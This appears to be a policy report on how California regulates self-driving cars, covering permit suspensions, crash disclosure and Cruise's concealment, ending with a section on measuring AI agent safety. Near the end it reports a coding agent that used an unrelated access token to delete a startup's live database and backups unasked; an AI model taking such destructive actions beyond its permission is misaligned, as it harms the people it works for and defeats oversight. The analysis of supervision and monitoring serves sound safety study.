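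This division of labor seems reasonable, because a fire chief knows which street has to be clear tonight but has no special knowledge of whether a driving system is safe. However, the zones only work on cars that can receive an instruction and drive away. They may fail when cars have stalled or lost their connection, which is when a fire department needs the zones most.

### Suspending Pony.ai, bargaining with Cruise

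Before 2026, when a permit holder's cars caused trouble, the DMV's formal options were to suspend or revoke the permit. In November 2021, it suspended the driverless testing permit of Pony.ai, a company with operations in California and China. One of Pony.ai's driverless test cars had hit a road divider and a traffic sign in Fremont the month before. Nobody was hurt and no other vehicle was involved. Pony.ai had held the permit for only six months.

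In May 2022, the DMV also revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers. While reviewing the company's renewal application, it found violations on the drivers' records, which Pony.ai was supposed to monitor. Here a routine check did catch a problem, though with the staff rather than the software. That April, Beijing had allowed Pony.ai to carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat. The two governments were looking at different fleets on different roads, but neither treated the other's judgment as decisive.

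Suspending a small test program does the public little harm, but a regulator may hesitate to suspend a large commercial service because that would strand customers and put people out of work. The DMV faced this problem with Cruise in August 2023. The day after the CPUC let Cruise expand its paid service in San Francisco, a group of its cars stalled and blocked traffic in the North Beach neighborhood. Less than a week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck on an emergency call.

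During its investigation, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed. No formal rule required this, but the DMV could threaten to suspend the permit if the company refused. Such an agreement can be quick and proportionate, but it depends on the company's consent and leaves outsiders unsure what the company must do to restore its fleet.

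Halving a fleet roughly halves the number of incidents a city should expect each day, but it doesn't make any one car safer. The limit was still in place in October, when Cruise had the crash that led to the loss of its driverless permits.

When the DMV suspends a company, its permission from the CPUC is automatically suspended too. The process for restoring that permission has been less clear. In 2018 the commission said it must first decide whether service could safely resume, but in 2020 it said only that it would wait for the DMV. Baker proposes that staff restore the permission once the company shows it has fixed the cause of the suspension, and refer disputed or novel cases to the commissioners. Unions had wanted local governments to approve each return.

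### The blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops that day, which would total 53 hours even if each had lasted only two minutes. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they can go. This is sensible when one car meets one broken light. During the blackout, the fleet passed through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, and so many cars asked for help at the same time that requests piled up. The cars waited in the street, which made the traffic worse.

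This kind of failure is hard to predict from test miles. The statistical methods for judging crash-free driving assume that one car's failure doesn't change the chance of another's. In a blackout, the cars fail together because they share software and remote staff. A test fleet of ten cars might have handled the dark traffic lights perfectly, since ten cars could hardly overwhelm the staff answering their requests.

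The blackout also happened in the California city where Waymo had been charging for driverless rides the longest. The company knew the streets very well, but it had no experience with simultaneous requests for help from a large fleet.

### Barred from the freeways

The April 2026 rules gave the DMV formal power to impose an operational restriction, which limits things like fleet size, area, road type, hours or weather without suspending the permit. The DMV used this power against Waymo on November 11, 2026.

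Waymo had 13 reported incidents involving freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the Bay Area in April and May. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that the company filed a voluntary software recall with the federal safety regulator and kept its cars off highways until it had an update. Waymo was driving on freeways again by late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

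On November 5, three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. The officers were running a traffic break, holding back the vehicles behind them to slow the whole freeway. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a video of an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to make it slow down.

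The DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that cars had kept entering construction zones despite restrictions and corrections after similar incidents on May 18. Waymo replied that an incident on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, and called the incidents "largely isolated".

Waymo may be partly right about frequency. At the spring's pace, it would have had more than 20 incursions between late July and November 5, and the DMV named only one construction closure from that period. This comparison is rough because the spring count includes Phoenix, the DMV may know of other cases, and nobody has published Waymo's freeway mileage. But the update could have prevented most of the incursions and still left too many. A construction crew on foot has no protection from a car that misreads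 a closure, and three cars made the same mistake on one day.

The order covers Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit. Waymo can still carry passengers on surface streets, where it provides over half a million trips a week across all its markets, and it can test on freeways with a specialist at the wheel. The DMV has in effect sent Waymo back to an earlier stage on one type of road. This restriction clearly suits the problem better than a full suspension, which would have ended the paid service across the state because of a fault that appeared on freeways.

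To return, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in its ODD, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV has announced no deadline and no required number of miles or successful tests, and by early December it had announced no change to the order. The order became public on November 17, six days after it took effect.

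Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips outside California, where the DMV has no authority. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Cars in Phoenix and Miami run closely related software, so a fault found in California is probably present there too. But other states had no power to make Waymo act on California's finding, so their riders depended on the company's decision.

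### Did the gates or the incidents decide?

Both agencies approved all four of Waymo's areas. Most of the major cutbacks followed something that had gone wrong in public. The main exception was Pony.ai's second loss of permission, where the DMV found the problem during a renewal. None of the major cutbacks followed a reported rate rising above a limit.

The approvals may still have had some effect. A company that expects a refusal may not apply, and preparing an application may lead it to fix problems nobody else hears about. Staff also asked for more on the fourth application, when recent events gave them a reason. But the approvals distinguished poorly between companies. On August 10, 2023, the CPUC approved Waymo and Cruise under the same test. Eight days later, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and by late October it had suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Waymo went on to expand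 across the state.

For ordinary crashes, success in one area seems to have carried over to others. The reduction in injury crashes was about as large in Waymo's figures through June 2026 as in the IIHS study, whose data ended in 2024, before Waymo expanded to many more neighborhoods. This is decent evidence that experience on one city's streets helps on another's, but it doesn't show that any new city would be equally safe, because Waymo chose where to expand.

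In both the blackout and the construction zones, the cars had trouble with a new condition rather than a new city. The blackout happened in Waymo's oldest paid area in California, and the construction zones were on freeways, which run through several of its areas. Approving service county by county is a poor way to stage permission for conditions like these. Before it allows Waymo back on freeways, the DMV wants evidence specifically about construction zones and emergency vehicles, which it could also have required before Waymo first carried passengers on freeways.

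## What did companies disclose after crashes, and what stayed hidden?

Most of California's cutbacks to self-driving operations came after something had gone wrong in public, so the state's response depended on what officials knew about the incident. The company usually knew far more, because its car had recorded the crash and its staff could review the data within hours. Its lawyers could then decide how much to send officials.

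Since 2021, the main duty to disclose crashes has come from the Standing General Order (SGO) of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. NHTSA's older early-warning reports were of little use for this purpose because they arrived quarterly, didn't identify cars with driving automation, and left out deaths unless someone had alleged a defect.

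### What the federal order requires

The SGO applies only to companies that NHTSA has named in it, which numbered 106 in May 2026. Under the current requirements, described in NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a company must report certain crashes on public roads if its system was on during the crash or at any point in the 30 seconds before it. The order covers both self-driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance.

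| Most serious feature of the crash | Self-driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Within 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car crashed alone or struck something | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
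| Less damage, and another vehicle struck the car | No report | No report |

Because of the 30-second window, a company can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off just before impact. A system can shut down this way without anyone intending to hide a crash. When a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign in Fremont in 2021, its driving system had shut down less than 2.5 seconds earlier. According to an account quoted by the California Assembly Transportation Committee, small rounding errors had caused the software to flag its estimate of the car's location as wrong.

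Before June 2025, companies had to report the most serious crashes within one day and update the report within ten. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency now allows five days. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, but NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash.

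The 2025 changes removed some crashes from the data. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticizes NHTSA for no longer requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes when a tow was the only reason to report them. For self-driving cars, the missing crashes are mainly minor ones in which someone else hits the car. NHTSA considers such "fender benders" less likely to reveal a defect. But if a self-driving car brakes for no reason and is lightly bumped from behind, the crash may now go unreported to federal regulators. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 may partly reflect the new rule.

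NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file monthly reports when they had nothing to disclose. This saves paperwork, but an outsider can no longer tell a company that had no crashes from one that forgot to file. The agency estimates that companies now spend a total of 19,208 hours a year complying with the order, down from 31,319. That averages about 180 hours per company, or roughly a month of one person's work, so the burden was probably not a strong reason to drop whole categories of crashes.

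The order is still in force, though its legal form may change. *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*, a note from the law firm Honigman, reports that the order was due to expire in April 2026 and that NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent regulation. In May 2026, NHTSA said it was keeping the order unchanged and asked for approval to collect the reports for three more years. It was still planning the regulation at that point. Companies were reporting new crashes that September.

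### What the crash reports can't show

AV companies reported 927 crashes in the year before June 2026, according to the committee. Since 2021, they have reported 1,352 in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas. These totals mostly show where the cars drive. NHTSA doesn't ask how many cars a company has or how far they travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the federal data alone.

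In 2026, NHTSA declined to add mileage to its reporting order. It said the order is an early-warning system for finding defects and doesn't need to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it could ask for mileage during an investigation. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo et al., 2026) accepts that the reports are useful for spotting incidents but warns against using them to rank companies. California's new mileage reports could supply some of the missing data, but only for driving in the state.

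Companies also differ in how many of their own crashes they know about. A company has to report a crash only after it has "notice" of it. Even a news story or a lawsuit counts as notice, whether or not the company has checked the facts. But NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies whose cars send back detailed data may report more crashes because they learn of more. This matters less for robotaxis, whose operators monitor them closely, than for privately owned cars with driver assistance.

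Ford learned of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, its hands-free driving system, only weeks after they happened, according to a federal investigation cited by Consumer Reports (2026). Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but hadn't designed the program to send back crash data. It learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post after two weeks, and of a crash in Philadelphia from federal investigators after a month.

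Consumer Reports wants any company that can monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice, replying that notice can come from any source. That doesn't really answer the objection, because a company that avoids collecting crash data will still have less to report.

The reports are also unverified. NHTSA wants them while the evidence is fresh, so it accepts allegations and incomplete accounts, and it rejected proposals for independent checks because they would cause delay. Companies must send updates if they receive important new information, but they don't have to seek it out. One crash can still appear more than once in the data, although NHTSA now usually asks only one company to report it. The agency found that duplicate reports added little and sometimes caused confusion. Occasionally, though, they gave a second company's version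 of events, which would be most valuable when the first company had left something out.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

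More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired to review the company's response. On October 3, Cruise staff held separate meetings with the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV. They planned to play the video and let officials see the dragging for themselves. Quinn Emanuel found that a poor internet connection probably interfered with the video in some of the meetings, and that Cruise staff didn't tell the officials about the dragging.

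Accounts of the DMV meeting differ. In its suspension order, the DMV said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped and that Cruise didn't mention any further movement. Cruise said it had played the full video. The committee mentions claims that Cruise paused the video before the dragging. Either way, Cruise could have avoided the dispute by telling the DMV about the dragging aloud.

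Cruise also showed journalists footage that ended before the dragging, and its first written report to NHTSA left the dragging out. NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) required that report within a day and an update within ten days. The update didn't mention the dragging either. The second omission is harder to blame on haste or a bad connection, since Cruise had had more than a week to describe what was on its own video.

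The DMV learned from another government agency that the car had moved again. It asked Cruise for the complete footage and received it on October 13. On October 24, it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules* cites the DMV's October 24 statement announcing the suspension of Cruise's permits, and adds that Cruise then withdrew its California service. Later accounts often say that the DMV revoked the permits, and the committee uses both "suspended" and "revoked." Cruise could seek reinstatement after a suspension, but it never regained permission to drive without a human.

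### What it cost Cruise

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change how they behaved after a collision. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, resigned that month, and the company dismissed nine other leaders in December. In a review published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

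In June 2024, the CPUC approved a $112,500 settlement with Cruise. That September, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. In November, it agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation. This admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's milder conclusion, and it's a reason to be careful with reviews that a company commissions of itself, even critical ones.

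The three payments total about $2.1 million. General Motors had by then spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so the fines alone would hardly have affected its decisions. Losing permission to operate did far more damage. General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. The committee reports that the company still uses Cruise's technology in its driver-assistance system.

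It isn't clear how much of this Cruise would have avoided by being open. A car dragging an injured person is a serious safety problem, and the DMV might have suspended the permits for that alone. Pony.ai's case suggests this, because the DMV suspended its driverless permit over a 2021 crash that injured nobody, although NHTSA accepted the company's software fix as sufficient for the three cars affected.

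### What counts as a trade secret

Cruise withheld a fact from regulators. In other disputes, the regulator had the information and the company wanted to keep it from the public. Waymo sued the DMV in January 2022 to keep parts of its deployment application confidential. Someone had requested the application under the state's public records law and then challenged Waymo's redactions, which covered subjects such as how Waymo handled emergencies and what its cars did at the limits of their ODD.

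Waymo argued that competitors could profit from the details, and that companies would tell the DMV less if they couldn't trust it to keep their secrets. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo that February and blocked the release. The second argument is stronger, since a regulator learns more from a frank document it must keep private than from a vague one it can publish. But residents then have to trust the DMV's judgment without seeing the evidence. The safety cases that companies must now describe to the DMV cover similar subjects, so this dispute will probably recur.

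After the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo went further and claimed that even the number of its cars that had stopped was confidential. Its lawyer made the claim when a judge, Robert Mason, asked about the number, according to a transcript of the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). The lawyer argued that anyone who compared the number with a map of the traffic lights that had lost power could work out how heavily Waymo used its fleet. He said Waymo routinely made the same claim for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports. Mason noted that the commission had not yet ruled on that claim.

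Mark Gruberg of the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance replied that the public's need to know what happens in an emergency should override any such claim. Cindy Reyes, a union representative, said that ride-hailing companies had used similar arguments to delay releasing data. Both speakers represented people who compete with Waymo for fares, but their point seems right. A total for one very unusual day reveals little about Waymo's business, and it would clearly help a city plan for an earthquake. The count of 1,593 long stops has since become public.

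The commission already applies stricter disclosure rules to human-driven ride-hailing. Kjos's *The CPUC Adopts Final Decision Mandating Transparency for Transportation Companies* explains that an August 2025 decision made most of the data in Uber's and Lyft's annual reports public by default. The companies can no longer file blanket requests for secrecy. The published data include accidents, citations and complaints, but the commission withholds drivers' names, exact coordinates and the details of assault allegations.

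That decision doesn't apply to self-driving cars, but it offers a sensible way to handle privacy. An exact pickup point and time could reveal where a passenger lives or which clinic they visited, so the commission publishes the census tract and a 30-minute window instead. Researchers can still use this kind of data to study traffic and accidents, so a privacy concern about one detail needn't keep the whole record secret.

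### Tesla's missing narratives

The SGO lets companies claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its ODD, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA told companies it would publish the rest, partly because police reports already make such information widely available. If a company files its claim properly, NHTSA withholds the field until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

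Outsiders often need those three fields most. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withholds all three on virtually all of its driver-assistance reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their narratives. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's driver-assistance reports, or nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert thinks Tesla probably also has the most miles of assisted driving, so its share of reports doesn't by itself show that its system is worse.

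Without a narrative, a crash report can leave basic questions unanswered. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted why the cars had stopped. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) covers a redacted report on a Tesla that crossed a median and killed a man. Because of the 30-second window, "engaged" in a federal report can mean either that the system was steering at impact or that the driver had taken control half a minute earlier, and a narrative could clarify which.

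When The Washington Post went to court to get the missing fields, Tesla argued that competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its hardware and software performed. This is plausible, but car buyers and safety researchers want to make the same judgment. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues that the facts of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. The other carmakers compete in the same market and publish their narratives, which supports this view.

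As of October 2026, Tesla was still redacting its driver-assistance reports, but it doesn't redact its account of every robotaxi crash. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in a public registry, reproduces Tesla's account of a September incident in Dallas. A robotaxi with two riders hit a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph, and one rider later reported seeking medical care. The account is short and reveals nothing about how the software works, so Tesla could presumably describe a fatal driver-assistance crash in the same way.

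### How officials and reporters found out anyway

In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority told the CPUC that emergency calls were an early source of information about stalled robotaxis. The reported failures were concentrated on downtown streets, bus and bike routes, and the 12% of streets where more than two thirds of the city's severe and fatal injuries occur. Stalled cars may do the most harm on these streets, but people are also around to notice them there. The authority pointed out that many failures happened late at night, and that most people wouldn't think to call 911 about a stopped car.

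Such reports can also describe behavior that crash-reporting rules don't cover. On September 23, 2026, someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for speeding in active school zones, and attached links to three videos. NHTSA opened a review 16 days later, although three videos can't show how often about 1,000 cars speed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists zero incidents reported by the manufacturer. Tesla hadn't necessarily broken a reporting rule, because speeding past a school without hitting anything isn't a crash.

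Reporters have also identified some of the crashes behind Tesla's redacted reports. The federal data still include the city, the month, the vehicle, its speed before the crash and the time of day. Lambert converts the time to the local time zone and looks for a matching crash in police statements and local news. This works best for deaths, because newspapers cover them. If a crash on a quiet road broke someone's leg, there may be no police statement or news story to match.

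Sometimes a competitor provides the information. At the January hearing on the blackout, Waymo's lawyer said a backlog of requests to its remote staff had caused delays "in some cases". Tesla pointed out to the commission in a later filing that Waymo had conceded more plainly in its written answers that the requests exceeded what its staff could handle. Tesla had an interest in embarrassing Waymo, but anyone could check the document it cited.

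### When hiding a crash pays

Each of these outside sources is patchy, and none can replace the company's own records. Lin and colleagues note that the operator usually has the fullest evidence and also a stake in what it shows. They don't argue for dismissing company data, since Waymo's mileage made better safety studies possible, but someone outside the company needs to be able to check it.

The DMV learned about the dragging because it talked with another agency, one of several groups of officials that Cruise had briefed separately. But NHTSA says federal law forbids it from giving confidential business information to state governments, so it couldn't simply have passed on a narrative that a company had redacted. California's 2026 rules get around this by requiring companies to send the state their full federal crash reports. The DMV can also demand sensor data, though it may have no reason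 to ask if a company's report is false.

A company's incentive to report a crash honestly depends on the chance of getting caught and on how much honesty would cost. Suppose a truthful report of a bad crash leads to a suspension that costs the company $50 million. If the company hides the worst part, there's a 50% chance that officials find out, suspend it anyway and add a $2 million fine. Hiding it then costs $26 million on average, so a company that cared only about money would hide it. With the same chance of discovery, the fine would have to be at least $50 million for honesty to cost no more than hiding it.

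Regulators can also reduce the penalty for companies that report honestly. If a truthful report led to a restriction costing $10 million, while concealment still risked the full suspension and the small fine, honesty would be the better choice by $16 million. In 2023 the DMV had no formal penalty short of suspension. In 2026 it gained the power to restrict a company's operations, so it can now treat a company that reports a dangerous fault more gently than one that hides it, although the rules don't require it to.

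## What takes the place of miles, takeovers and streets for a software agent?

A safety rate for a self-driving car depends on the number of events such as crashes, the miles driven, and the conditions the car drove in. A rate for a software agent needs equivalents of all three, but they are harder to define. The developer can divide the number of events by tasks, actions, hours or dollars, and the ranking of agents may change with that choice.

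The most detailed public data on agents in use come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper uses two sources from late 2025 and early 2026. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the company could follow whole sessions of work. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a command or sending an email) from agents that customers had built on Claude. The sample covers thousands of customers, but Anthropic had no reliable way to link the calls into sessions, so it had to study each one in isolation. Claude classified the data, for instance by whether a human was involved. Staff checked its judgments against internal data where they could, but privacy limits kept them from reading the customers' conversations.

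### Which events to count

The closest counterpart of a disengagement is a human intervention. But an agent can also ask for permission before it acts, which a car can't do for every maneuver, so refused approvals are another event to count. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. Nearly all of those actions may have been sound, or people may be clicking "yes" without reading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem for agents that ask only about risky steps. Someone would have to check a sample of the approved actions to find out which explanation is right.

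People can also undo much of what an agent does, but not a crash. A count of reversed actions would include mistakes that got past the approval stage, as well as cases where the user changed their mind. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the sampled actions as irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

An agent's unauthorized actions resemble a car leaving its operational design domain (ODD). Counting them requires defining "unauthorized", because an agent may hold a password that lets it do things its user never meant to allow.

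Harm to third parties is the closest equivalent to a crash, and the public cares about it most. A crash leaves a damaged car and often a witness, but if an agent sends a private document to the wrong person, the victim may never learn of it or may not know that an agent was responsible. A low count of harms is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an agent than a low count of crashes is for a car.

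### Why experienced users interrupt more

New users of Claude Code (fewer than 50 sessions) let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) If a regulator counted interruptions as failures, the agent would appear to perform worse for experienced users.

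Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. By default, Claude Code requires users to approve each action, so a beginner can reject a bad one before it happens and has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more correction.

An invented example shows how little we can learn from the interruption rate alone. Suppose an agent attempts five harmful actions in every 100 turns, whoever is using it.

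| User | Refused in advance | Interrupted in time | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks every action first | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Lets the agent run and watches it | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Approves everything without reading | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The most careful user and the most careless one both have an interruption rate of zero. Also counting refused approvals would distinguish these two, but it wouldn't distinguish the careless user from someone whose agent makes no mistakes.

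Anthropic takes the rising interruption rate as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the agent, but The Decoder, a technology news site, writes that they "don't intervene much more often". Both descriptions are fair, since the rate nearly doubles but users still leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted. The data can't show how many bad actions went unnoticed in those turns, a gap that disengagement reports also had.

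Many interruptions have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was that users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 19%, users had received enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. These resemble the courtesy takeovers that muddled California's figures.

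Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of improvement than a falling disengagement rate alone, because success rose at the same time. But these figures are per session, so they can't be compared directly with the 5% and 9% of turns. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which measures Claude Code use from outside Anthropic, also separates the two units, using turns to study autonomy and sessions to study supervision.

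An intervention doesn't mean the task failed. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. That is sensible for estimating a success rate, but those tasks may include some of the failures that are hardest to spot.

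The design of the product can change the rate too. Cursor, which makes coding tools, has a mode in which a second AI system reviews some of the agent's actions. The reviewer blocks about 4% of these actions, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue without asking the user. About 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption, compared with roughly 40% previously at some business customers. The reviewer now handles problems that used to reach the user, so the drop doesn't show that the underlying agent became safer.

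### What to divide by

Tasks are the most natural measure of exposure, because a task is what the user asks for, but a count gives the same weight to tasks of very different sizes. The median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, while by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes.

Dividing by actions solves part of this problem but makes agents that take fewer actions per task look more dangerous. Suppose two agents each complete 1,000 tasks and each delete one file they should have kept. If the first takes 50 actions per task and the second takes ten, the second has five times the first's error rate per action, even though their error rates per task are the same.

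Hours have a similar flaw, because the number of harms per hour depends on how fast an agent works. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. That ratio helps show how much the agents were doing and how thinly people might have to spread their attention. But Anthropic offers a mode in which one of its models produces output 2.5 times as fast. An agent that did the same work in this mode, with the same mistakes, could cause up to 2.5 times as many harms per hour.

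For an agent that pays bills, the amount of money handled may be the best measure. It shows how much was at stake, but it counts one $100,000 payment the same as a thousand $100 payments, even though the small payments give the agent a thousand chances to choose the wrong recipient. It also doesn't capture harms that have no price, such as a leaked medical record.

Evaluators sometimes measure a task by how long it would take a person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, uses this to calculate a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March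 2025.

Human time is an uneven measure of difficulty, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. Between two and 30 minutes of human time, the tasks hardly became more difficult for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An hour of human work may vary in difficulty, much as a mile of driving does between an empty road and San Francisco.

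None of these measures is best for every purpose. A rate for a particular harm makes more sense if it is based on the number of occasions when that harm was possible. A deletion rate could use only tasks in which the agent could delete something important, and a payment error rate could use only payments. This avoids the flaw in California's new hard-braking data, where the events come from faster roads but the miles come from all roads.

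### Permitted scope and autonomy

A rate measured within one permitted scope, the agent's counterpart of an ODD, may not hold in another. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures from November 2026 in which agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. An agent given equal numbers of each would have a 52% success rate overall, and the same agent would have a 74% rate if nine tenths of its tasks were checks.

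The difference between a test and real work matters even more. METR makes its tasks self-contained and well specified so that they are fair to both the models and the people they are compared with. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work for a new hire or freelancer with little background on the project. Real work often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. Models are also weaker at judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the results useful.

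*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style time-horizon estimates with data from agents in use at OpenAI and Google. For tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizon is 33 times the one OpenAI found in practice and 41 times the one Google found. Some of this gap may come from Naam's method, which infers METR horizons from another capability score. Still, the gap is a good reason not to use test results to predict how agents will perform at work. Time horizons are also based on whether the model completed the task, so they are little help in judging what it might have damaged along the way.

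Scope describes what an agent can touch. Several researchers have proposed separate scales for how much a human supervises it. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user directs every action.
2. As a collaborator, the user plans and works alongside the agent.
3. As a consultant, the user gives advice while the agent leads.
4. As an approver, the user is consulted only about failures and risky steps.
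5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses these levels to sort agents by risk, and cites the driving automation scale as an example of how regulation can be based on levels. But the terminology is not settled. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents these agent levels alongside an older scale in which the AI, rather than the user, is the consultant. "Collaborator" is level 2 on one scale and level 3 on the other, so a rule that referred only to "level 3 agents" would be ambiguous.

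A car's automation level depends largely on its design, while an agent's level can change whenever the user turns on automatic approval. Certifying the product therefore wouldn't be enough, and regulators would need to know the setting in use for each task. The level also can't replace limits on what the agent is permitted to do, because an agent that sorts holiday photos unsupervised is less worrying than one that has access to a payroll and occasionally asks for approval.

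People tend to supervise complicated work less closely. In Anthropic's sample, humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. A test car has a safety driver on every street, but an agent may have the least supervision on the work that is hardest to check.

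### A deleted database

PocketOS is a small company that makes reservation and payment software for car rental firms. On April 24, 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The founder described the accident the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

The agent was doing a routine job in staging, a copy of the system for testing, when a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. According to a post on bubbles.town, it searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but it could also delete live data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that Railway's system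 deleted the volume after a single call, without asking for confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds and led to a 30-hour outage. Railway later recovered the data, apparently in full, and extended its policy of delaying deletions, according to Tom's Hardware.

It's debatable whether the deletion was unauthorized. Nobody had asked for it, but the token allowed it. A form with a single box for "unauthorized action" would lose this distinction, which is the most useful fact about the accident. A good event record would include:

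- the time, the task, and the versions of the model and the software around it
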